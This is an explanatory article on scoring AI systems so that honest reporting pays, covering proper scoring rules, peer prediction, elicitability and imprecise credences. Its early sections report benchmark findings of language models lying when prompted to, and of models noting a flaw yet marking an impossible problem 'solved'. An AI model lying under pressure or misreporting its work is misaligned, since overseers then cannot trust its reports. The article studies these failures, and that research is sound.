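# Incentives for honest AI reports: proper scoring rules, peer prediction and counterfactual oracles

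## What an honest report is and two ways to guarantee one

Incentive design for honest AI is the study of how to score an AI system's answers so that the system scores highest by reporting what it believes. Much of the mathematics predates AI systems. From 1950 onwards, meteorologists and statisticians worked out how to grade a forecaster so that she does best by stating her real estimate, and economists found auctions in which a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her. AI safety researchers now study three kinds of design. A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what later happens. Peer prediction grades an answer against other answers when nobody can look up the facts. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

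Suppose an engineer gives a language model the drawings and load calculations for a road bridge and asks for the probability that the design is sound, meaning that the bridge would carry the loads in its specification. The model answers 97%. The engineer might wonder whether 97% is the model's own estimate and, separately, whether the bridge would stand. The subject is difficult mostly because she can never directly check the model's estimate, though she can sometimes check the bridge.

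### Honest reports and truthful reports

A person's or system's credence in a statement is the probability they give it. The model's answer of 97% is honest if its credence that the design is sound is 0.97, and dishonest if its credence is 0.6 and it says 97% because engineers tend to like that answer. Whether the report is honest doesn't depend on whether the design is actually sound. If the drawings contain an error that nobody could have spotted, an honest answer of 97% will still mislead the engineer.

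*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defined the terms that most later work uses. A system is honest if it makes only statements that it believes, and truthful if it makes only, or almost only, statements that are true. Truthfulness is easiest to apply to unqualified statements such as "the design is sound". It is harder to apply to "there is a 97% chance that the design is sound", because we can't tell from one bridge whether 97% was the right number. For probabilities, the closest equivalent is calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives statements a probability of 97%, 97% of them turn out to be true.

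An honest report can be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on a call that happens to be wrong. The other wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules an accurate call. Both are honest but mistaken, the first because he lacks better evidence and the second because he has a bad model of the world. The paper also proves that, in suitable environments, once a system is capable enough and its evidence settles the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The evidence about a bridge design often doesn't settle the question. If the soil survey is missing, for example, the best available estimate can still be wrong.

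Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard for AI, partly because a system required only to say what it believes would have an incentive to believe whatever it benefits from saying. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reply that this worry comes from too narrow a definition of honesty. They borrow a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary answers, correctly, that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She has been dishonest, even though her answer is true and she believes it. On their account, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reasons for trust.

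This objection to the word is fair, and it shows a real limit of scoring. A model could state its exact credence that the deck will hold and keep quiet about its doubts over the foundations without lowering its score. Scoring schemes aim to make a report match the model's credence on the question asked, and "honest" has that narrow sense from here on. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead call a predictor honest when it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so that an answer's effects have no influence on its content. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think such a predictor, which its designers intend as a tool, can only be reliable or unreliable, not honest or dishonest.

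### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

An honest report matches the model's credence, but developers cannot directly reward that match in a system whose internal workings they cannot interpret. As Friedl and colleagues stress, developers can build a training objective only from things they observe, and they cannot observe such a system's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, calling the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

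One workaround is to use a stand-in for belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked a model neutral questions several times, treated its consistent answers as its beliefs, and then checked whether it contradicted them when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. This let them measure honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ten prominent models in the 2025 paper lied in 27% to 63% of cases. The top entries on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard now lie in about 4%, though models that are evasive or have no stable belief are also counted as not lying. The method would still count a model as honest if it gave the same false answer with and without a reason to lie, because its beliefs are inferred from its own reports.

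A single reply can also contain more than one report. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was solvable and the other described a physically impossible state, such as a beam that carries more than its collapse load. Every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 stated the flaw, but in 11 the model then answered a corrected problem and marked the original as "solved".

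An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw, but software that read only the status would not. The wording of the options also mattered. When Yang and Wang retested four models with the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect, three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, although three also solved fewer of the valid ones. So a gap between what a model has noticed and what it reports need not involve anything like a motive to deceive. But because the two can differ, a designer must decide which part of the output is the report before she can score it.

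### Reward, policy and training

The engineer cannot score how well the report matches the AI's credence, so she has to score something observable, chosen so that the honest report gets the best score. A few terms from machine learning make this precise.

A reward is a number that a judge or a formula assigns to an answer. A policy is the rule that sets how probable each of a system's outputs is for every input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model is already a policy, because at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Training with rewards adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The expected value of a reward is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook goal, for example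 in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Now suppose the engineer will eventually find out whether the design was sound. She asks for a plain verdict and awards one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If a model has credence 0.8 that the design is sound, its expected reward is 0.8 for answering "sound" and 0.2 for "not sound". It therefore does best by giving the verdict it assigns the higher credence, which is the honest one. By rewarding truth, which she can observe, the engineer gives the model an incentive to be honest, even when the honest verdict turns out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues make the same point about a referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review upholds.

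The scheme is too crude to show the engineer how confident the model is, because models with credence 0.51 and 0.99 both answer "sound". To learn the model's credence, she needs a proper scoring rule, which grades the stated probability.

### Incentive guarantees and verification guarantees

An incentive guarantee is a proof that honest reporting maximises the objective, the quantity that training pushes upwards. For the one-point scheme, the proof is just that if p, the credence in "sound", is above one half, then p is greater than 1 − p. Proper scoring rules are the standard example. They give an expert her highest expected score when she reports her actual probabilities, assuming that her prediction cannot influence the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) identify this assumption and then drop it in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.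 An incentive guarantee concerns only the objective, so a mathematician can prove it without inspecting any system or answer, even before anyone has built a system.

A verification guarantee is a proof or test that a given system or answer has some property, regardless of what the system aims at. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an ambitious version with three components: a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probabilistic bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Engineers have long used simpler versions. For the bridge, the engineer can run the design through structural-analysis software to check whether it carries the load. Yang and Wang checked their own answer key in a similar way, requiring two independent methods to agree to one part in a million on every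 graded answer and rechecking part of the set with a third-party solver.

The software doesn't check what the model believed. Suppose the model's credence that the design is sound is only 0.3, but it answers "sound" anyway. This dishonest answer passes if the design is in fact sound, while an honest mistake about an unsound design fails. That is often exactly what the engineer wants.

However, the guarantee covers only the property she wrote down, in the world as the software models it. US bridge specifications, for example, aim at a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, but according to a column in the bridge magazine Aspire (2008), this figure applies to a single member, such as one girder. When a girder in a multi-girder bridge softens, its neighbours can take up the load, so the figure for the whole bridge is different. An engineer who verified every member against the target would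 have verified something close to the bridge's soundness, but she would still need an argument that the bridge as a whole is sound.

### From an honest optimum to honest reports

Incentive designers hope that a proof about an objective can justify trust in an actual system's answers. Their argument has four premises.

1. Honest reporting maximises the objective.
2. The conditions of that proof hold: the outcome, or a set of other reports, is available for scoring, and the report does not affect the outcome.
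3. Training produces a system at or near the maximum.
4. The system reports in the same way on questions that nobody ever scores.

Therefore the system's reports are honest.

The argument assumes that language models have beliefs to report. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether they do, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single number inferred for each case, read as a degree of belief, predicts well how the most capable models respond to 16 different prompts about that case.

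An economist who pays human forecasters is mostly done once the conditions of the proof hold, because the forecasters already want the money and she pays for each forecast she requests. An AI developer must also create the forecaster through training, and then wants to use it on questions for which it will never receive a reward. Any one of the four premises can fail while the others hold.

The objective may reward dishonesty. If the engineer lets her client grade the answers, and the client prefers good news, a report of 97% will score higher than an honest 60%. A subtler problem is that a dishonest report may score as well as an honest one. Suppose the engineer asks for a probability but awards one point for any number on the correct side of 50%. If the model's credence is 80%, reporting 80% earns the maximum expected score, but so does reporting 99%. The objective can guarantee honesty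 only if honest reporting is the only way to reach the maximum.

Even when the objective is right, the conditions it depends on may be missing. One problem is that bridges rarely fail. At a failure probability of 2 in 10,000, an engineer who watched 1,000 girders should expect 0.2 failures. She would most likely see none, which would give her almost no evidence to tell a well-judged 99.98% from a careless 99.9%. Another problem is that she may act on the report. If she reads 60%, adds steel, and the bridge then stands, she is scoring the model against an outcome that was partly caused by its own answer.

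Training must also find the maximum. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem in their proposal. Even with an honest objective, training selects one predictor from a very large number of possible ones, and they need further assumptions to bound the chance of selecting a dangerous one. The usual measure of the shortfall is regret, the expected score that a system loses by reporting something other than the best report. Low regret does not guarantee an honest report, because a model that reports 83% when its credence is 80% may lose so little score that training hardly corrects it.

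Finally, the engineer may train the model on thousands of designs with known answers and then ask about a new kind of bridge that nobody knows how to check. No reward depends on that answer. Friedl and colleagues consider this the main difference between training a model and running an auction. The auctioneer hands over the object, so the bidder has a reason to bid her true valuation every time. A model in use has only the disposition that training happened to leave in it. As long as the engineer judges correctly in training, a disposition to report the model's beliefs earns full reward, but so does a disposition to report whatever she would judge correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest disposition.

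## Proper scoring rules and why honesty maximises the score

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster always maximises her expected score by stating her actual credence, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. A flat fee for any answer is proper, because no report beats the honest one, but it gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

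Proper scoring rules came out of weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first trying, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with first clearly stating the general condition for such a rule in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports "his actual subjective probabilities".

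### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reported probability. The Brier score, or quadratic score, is the penalty (r − x)². A forecaster who reports 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Some authors negate the score so that higher is better, which doesn't change the argument.

If the forecaster's credence is p, her expected penalty is

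p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides multiply out to r² − 2pr + p. The forecaster chooses only r, so she cannot change the term p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain she is about the event. The term (r − p)² is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise. Her credence is therefore the only best report, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Her regret is the squared distance between report and credence.

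If a model's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between the report and the credence. Because the gap is squared, small departures from honesty increase the penalty very little. A model that reports 83% when its credence is 80% adds only 0.0009 to its expected penalty per question.

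Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's penalty is −log of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event has probability p and reports r, her expected penalty is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), and its slope with respect to r is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the penalty is lowest at r = p and this rule is strictly proper too.

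The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty. A forecaster who says 100% and turns out wrong receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Suppose a model has credence 99.98% that a girder will hold but reports 99.9%. Reporting 90% with a credence of 70% adds 62,500 times as much expected penalty as that error under the Brier score, but only about 320 times as much under the logarithmic score. Someone who cares about rare failures has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

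The Brier and logarithmic scores are both widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is also the standard loss for training language models to predict text.

### Why a linear score rewards exaggeration

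If the penalty were the plain distance between r and x instead of its square, the best report for a credence of 0.7 would be complete certainty. The expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls all the way to r = 1.

| Expected penalty at credence 0.7 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic (natural log) | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
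| Linear | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives other sensible-looking formulas that fail in the same way. One criterion for comparing statistical models penalises a forecast by the squared error of its mean plus its stated variance. It is meant to reward forecasts that are both accurate and precise, but a forecaster does best under it by reporting her mean and a variance of zero, however uncertain she is. A designer therefore has to check a formula's incentives with algebra rather than rely on intuition.

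### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a single picture describes them all. The statistician Leonard Savage published it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general version. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls it perhaps the best way to think about the subject.

A scoring rule in which higher scores are better can be built from a convex curve G, one that sags like a hanging chain, drawn above a horizontal axis of probability from 0 to 1. The score for a report r comes from the tangent to the curve at r, extended to both ends of the axis. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it doesn't. If G′ is the slope of the curve, these heights are G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and G(r) − rG′(r).

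A forecaster with credence p has an expected score of p times the line's right-hand height plus (1 − p) times its left-hand height, which is the line's height at p. A line that touches a sagging curve never rises above it, so her expected score can't exceed G(p). She reaches G(p) by reporting p, which selects the line that touches the curve at p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report gives her a lower expected score, so the rule is strictly proper.

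Every proper scoring rule also comes from such a convex curve, subject to some technical conditions on infinite scores. Under any scoring rule, the expected score from a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against credence. If the rule is proper, an honest forecaster's expected score always lies on the highest of these lines, so it traces their upper edge, which is convex because the lines are straight.

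For the negative Brier score, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). The line that touches it at 0.9 runs from −0.81 at the left edge to −0.01 at the right. At 0.7 the curve is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.25, and the gap of 0.04 is her regret for reporting 0.9 when she believes 0.7. Her actual penalty is the gap at the edge that matches the outcome, which is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) draws the penalty this way.

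The choice of scoring rule determines how much expected score a forecaster loses through a small error at each credence. The more sharply the curve G bends at p, the faster the tangent line falls away from it, and the greater the loss. For a small error e, this loss, or regret, is about half the curvature (the second derivative of G) times e². The Brier curve has curvature 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size produces the same regret at every credence. The logarithmic curve has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a credence of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so a small error produces about 25 times as much regret at 0.99 as at 0.5.

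Gneiting and Raftery give a practical interpretation of curvature, drawn from work by the statistician Mark Schervish. Each probability can be treated as the threshold for some decision. For example, one engineer adds steel unless she is 90% sure of a design, and another unless she is 99.9% sure. The curvature at a threshold is the weight the rule gives to getting that decision right. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

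Under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster's honest report gets the best expected score, but the rules can rank inaccurate reports differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The forecast of 0.51 has the better expected score under the Brier rule, while 0.9 does better under the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, more data won't settle which ranking is right, because that depends on what counts as a good forecast.

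If a designer puts all the bending at one point, the curve becomes a V. Every report on the same arm of the V has the same line, and so gets the same score. With the corner of the V at 0.5, this is the engineer's scheme of one point for any number on the correct side of 50%, which is why exaggerating did not lower the score in that scheme.

V-shaped rules are still useful for encouraging research. A strictly proper rule makes honesty the forecaster's best choice once she has her credence, but it may not pay her enough to do any research first. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, study a forecaster who can buy one piece of evidence while payments must stay within fixed limits. For a yes/no question, a V-shaped rule with its point at her initial probability gives her the strongest incentive to buy the evidence. The designer gets more effort but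 a less precise answer. McCarthy proposed a more drastic way to encourage effort, which was to sell the weatherman the business that depends on the forecast, along with a fair side bet on the weather.

### What other rewards elicit

People often want something other than the probability of a single event, such as the best answer from a list or an estimate of a cost. Statisticians call a property of someone's beliefs elicitable if some score makes it best to report that property honestly.

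A rule that gives one point for a correct answer elicits the answer the model thinks most probable, but not how probable the model thinks it is. The same was true of the engineer's plain verdicts. With more than two possible answers, the model may name one in which its credence is below one half. For example, a model with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three causes of a crack will name the first.

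For a numerical quantity such as next year's repair bill, the penalty determines which summary of her distribution the forecaster should report. Witkowski and colleagues recall the standard results that squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median, the value that the bill is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. This also explains why the linear score does not elicit a probability. It elicits the median, which for a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is 1 whenever the event is more likely than not, so a forecaster who thinks the event has a 70% chance should report 1 instead of 0.7.

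For some properties, no scoring rule gives the honest report a higher expected score than every other report. The best-known example is the variance, the usual measure of spread. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) explains that the variance fails a test that dates back to Kent Osband in 1985. The test requires that if two beliefs have the same honest report, any mixture of them has that report too.

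No formula that calculates a score from the reported variance and the actual bill alone can make honesty the best policy for every forecaster. A forecaster who is certain that the bill will be 0 should report a variance of 0, and so should one who is certain that it will be 10 million. Suppose a formula makes 0 the best report for both. A third forecaster thinks the two bills equally likely, so her expected score from any report is the average of what that report would earn the other two. Reporting 0 is therefore best for her as well, but her honest answer is 25 (in squared millions).

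Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, is not elicitable either, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021). The mode, or most probable value, of a continuous quantity is also not elicitable if the forecaster's distribution may have any shape. Unlike the other examples, the mode passes Osband's test.

A designer who wants the variance can usually get it indirectly. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) notes that the variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, and both of those means are elicitable. The undecided forecaster would report a mean of 5 and a mean square of 50, which gives the correct variance of 50 − 25 = 25. Alternatively, the designer can ask for the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, popular in meteorology, applies the Brier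 score to the question "will the value be at most y?" for every y and adds up the results. The designer can then compute any property from an honestly reported distribution. The impossibility results apply only when the designer asks for one number and scores it alone.

### What the proof assumes

The Brier proof relies on the two conditions from the bridge example, that the outcome becomes known and that the report doesn't affect it. The penalty can't be computed without the outcome x, and the algebra holds p fixed while the report r varies.

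The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, follows the usual practice of calling such a forecaster rational, but people can have sensible reasons to want something else.

One reason is risk aversion. Liu and Saona describe an investor who pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (r − x)²] for a forecast of whether a project will succeed, where r is the reported probability and x is 1 on success and 0 on failure. The analyst's credence is 0.75. If she reports it, she receives 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she receives 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75. A moderately risk-averse analyst, commonly modelled as valuing money by its logarithm, does best by reporting about 0.66 rather than 0.75.

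If the investor knows exactly how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments to cancel the effect of risk aversion. Usually she doesn't know this. Liu and Saona show that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the only fixed payment rules that are proper at every level of risk aversion in their model are flat fees and rules that pay one amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. With these rules, the investor learns at most which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely.

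Lotteries avoid the problem. The investor offers a single fixed prize and lets the report determine the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the prize wants the highest chance of getting it, however she feels about risk. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) cites a method of this type by the economist Edi Karni. The investor draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is below the report, the analyst wins the prize if the project succeeds. Otherwise she wins it with probability z. An honest report gives her whichever bet she prefers for every possible z. If she believes the project will succeed with probability p and reports r, her chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2, so a dishonest report lowers it by half the Brier regret.

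This still requires the prize to be worth the same to her whether or not the project succeeds. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) names this as the only assumption lotteries need, and notes continuing debate over whether they work better than ordinary payments in practice. A contractor who would be ruined if the bridge failed might value a prize much more in that case, and would then overstate the chance of failure.

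Risk aversion is less of a worry for a model in training. If the objective is the average of the scores, it is risk-neutral. It stops being risk-neutral if a developer applies a curved function to the scores before averaging them.

### Contests with one winner

Organisers rarely pay forecasters their scores. Most rank forecasters by score and reward the top, so a forecaster who wants to come first can sometimes improve her chances by misreporting her credence. Witkowski and colleagues consider one event and two forecasters, with credences 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event fails to happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she reports something above 0.9 and the other forecaster stays honest, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has probability 0.8.

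Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, used this sort of strategy. Landgraf modelled the games, then modelled what rivals were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Even when everybody is honest, a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning the prize, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) pointed out in an earlier version of their paper. If an event has a true probability of 0.5 and two rivals say 0.4 and 0.6, one of them will be closer to the outcome than the forecaster who says 0.5, whatever happens.

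The same thing can happen in model selection even if the models don't forecast strategically. Suppose a developer scores two models on a single event with a true probability of 0.8 and keeps the one with the higher score. If one model's forecast is 0.8 and the other's is 0.9, she will keep the overconfident model four times out of five. Testing on many unrelated events reduces the problem.

A contest is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best strategy for every participant. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly best. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one.

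Their repair is a lottery in which each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser scores each contestant with a strictly proper rule that gives scores between 0 and 1, then adds to her chance 1/n times her score minus the others' average. The chances always add up to 1. A contestant cannot affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, using 1 minus the Brier penalty as the score, the forecaster with credence 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 0.95. The more obvious method of dividing each score by the total would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and so biases reports towards less likely outcomes.

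As those percentages show, the lottery favours the most accurate forecaster only slightly. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is small when there are many contestants. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1.

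This version guarantees honesty only if contestants believe the events are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Ten questions about the same election would not meet this condition. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a weaker standard, approximate honesty, under which any report further than a set distance from the forecaster's beliefs must be strictly beaten by some alternative.

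## Eliciting beliefs that are imprecise or inconsistent

In the Brier proof, the forecaster has one definite credence p and is scored on one report about it. A real forecaster may have credences on different questions that contradict each other, or evidence too weak to support any single number. Proper scoring rules handle both cases badly, for different reasons.

### Inconsistent credences lose whatever happens

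Suppose a model has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. If a developer asks about rain and applies the Brier score, the model minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.6. The same holds if the developer asks about no rain. But whether or not it rains, the two reports together receive a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while reporting 0.5 both times would give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

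Checking each report against the model's own credence doesn't reveal this loss. That calculation gives an expected penalty of 0.24 per question, or 0.48 in total, which looks better than 0.50 but is impossible whatever the weather.

Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Suppose a forecast gives a probability for each event in a finite list, and its total penalty is the sum of the penalties from one continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty however the events turn out. They also proved that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case.

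Their example uses two events, one of which can't happen without the other, such as heavy rain and rain. A forecaster who gives heavy rain 0.95 and rain 0.55 is incoherent. Compare her with one who gives heavy rain 0.6 and rain 0.9:

| Total Brier penalty | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Coherent (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.17 |

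The proof is geometric. In the first example, the two reports form a point whose coordinates are the reported probabilities of rain and no rain. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent reports form the straight line between them. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the report closer to both corners, so the penalty falls by the squared length of the move, 0.02, whether or not it rains. The same argument works for other proper rules, with the gap between the convex curve and its tangent replacing squared distance.

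Bruno de Finetti proved the result for the Brier score in 1974. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extended it to rules that don't simply add up a separate penalty for each event.

The theorem matters for AI because training responds to the penalties that occur, not the ones the model expects. A developer who trains on the total score therefore pushes the reports towards coherence. The model might revise its credences, so that it now gives rain 0.5 and reports 0.5. Or it might keep its conflicting credences and learn to adjust only the numbers it reports. The scores are the same either way, so the developer can't use them to tell which has happened. Adjusted reports also reveal less about the model's original credences, since credences of 0.6 and 0.6 and credences of 0.9 and 0.9 are both reported as 0.5 and 0.5.

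The incentive to be coherent is weak when the inconsistency is small. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 + d, the guaranteed extra loss under the Brier score is d²/2. Coherence also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Reports of 0.99 for rain and 0.01 for no rain are coherent, but they incur a loss of 1.96 if it stays dry.

### When one number hides how much the forecaster knows

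Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares two coins. You know that the first is fair. All you know about the second is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone in the debate agrees that your credence in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. For the second coin, you could average over the possible chances and get 0.5 again. The philosopher James Joyce objects that this treats you as having some reason to rule out the other chances, when you have none. On Joyce's view, your belief should be a credal set, here the whole range of probabilities that your evidence leaves open.

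A cautious forecaster with a narrower range, [0.3, 0.7], chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected penalty. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the chance of heads. A report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.30 if the chance is 0.3, and so does a report of 0.4 if the chance is 0.7. She therefore reports 0.5, as she would if she were certain that the coin was fair. Her report doesn't distinguish these two cases, though someone deciding whether to pay for more test flips would want to know which one applies.

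*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a forecaster reports 0.5 under the Brier score if 0.5 lies within her range, and otherwise reports the end of the range nearest to 0.5. Using another strictly proper rule can replace 0.5 with a different value, about 0.577 in one of the paper's examples, but she still reports only one number.

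### Why no ordinary score elicits a credal set

One way to handle imprecise beliefs is to let the forecaster report a range of probabilities and score the range. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) first require the honest range to have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in that range. They prove that only a rule that gives every report the same score meets this requirement.

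The report "anywhere from 0 to 1" shows why. A completely ignorant forecaster's set of probabilities for rain includes both 0 and 1. For this report to be her best option under both, it must score at least as well as every other report whether or not it rains. But then a better-informed forecaster could also make it, and her honest report could at most tie with it.

That is a demanding standard, and other proofs assume less. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. *Scoring imprecise credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) generalised their result slightly and set out six premises, stated here for a single proposition.

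1. Imprecision: a belief can be a set of numbers between 0 and 1, including any closed interval.
2. Quantifiability: a non-negative number measures how inaccurate a belief is.
3. Extensionality: that number depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
4. Continuity: similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
5. Admissibility: if one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, anyone who counts the second as rational must also count the first.
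6. Strict immodesty: judging by accuracy alone, a rational person counts only her own belief as rational.

The six cannot all hold. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler ask what it is rational to believe, but the mathematics also applies to incentives. If "inaccuracy" means the penalty and "rational belief" means the best report, strict immodesty means that the rule is strictly proper.

Schoenfield gives a simpler proof from three conditions. First, when the belief is a single number, the measure must agree with an ordinary continuous measure of accuracy. Second, accuracy must range from 0 to 1 and reach both ends. Third, no belief may dominate a coherent belief, precise or imprecise, by being more accurate in one case and no less accurate in the other.

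Suppose a designer extends the Brier score to ranges and gives [0.3, 0.7] a penalty of 0.30 if the coin lands heads. A precise report of about 0.452 has the same penalty on heads and a penalty of about 0.205 on tails. Whichever report has the lower penalty on tails therefore dominates the other. The designer can avoid this only by giving the two reports identical penalties, and then the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the range. A precise report that matches the range's penalty on heads always exists, because the penalties for precise reports run from 0 to 1 without gaps.

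Comparing accuracy without assigning it numbers doesn't fully avoid the problem. A forecaster whose range for heads is [0.3, 0.7] has the same range for tails, so her belief as a whole is equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. The same is true of a precise credence of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when it lands tails, and would therefore dominate 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that an interest in accuracy can't explain why anyone should have imprecise credences. She also doubts whether credal sets describe a real psychological state, since philosophers have no agreed account of how a person with one would act differently.

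### Giving up a premise

Dropping the continuity requirement is hard to justify, even though continuity looks like a mathematical convenience. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the measure would then have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, and they can see no principled reason for that. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either, because the proof already covers them.

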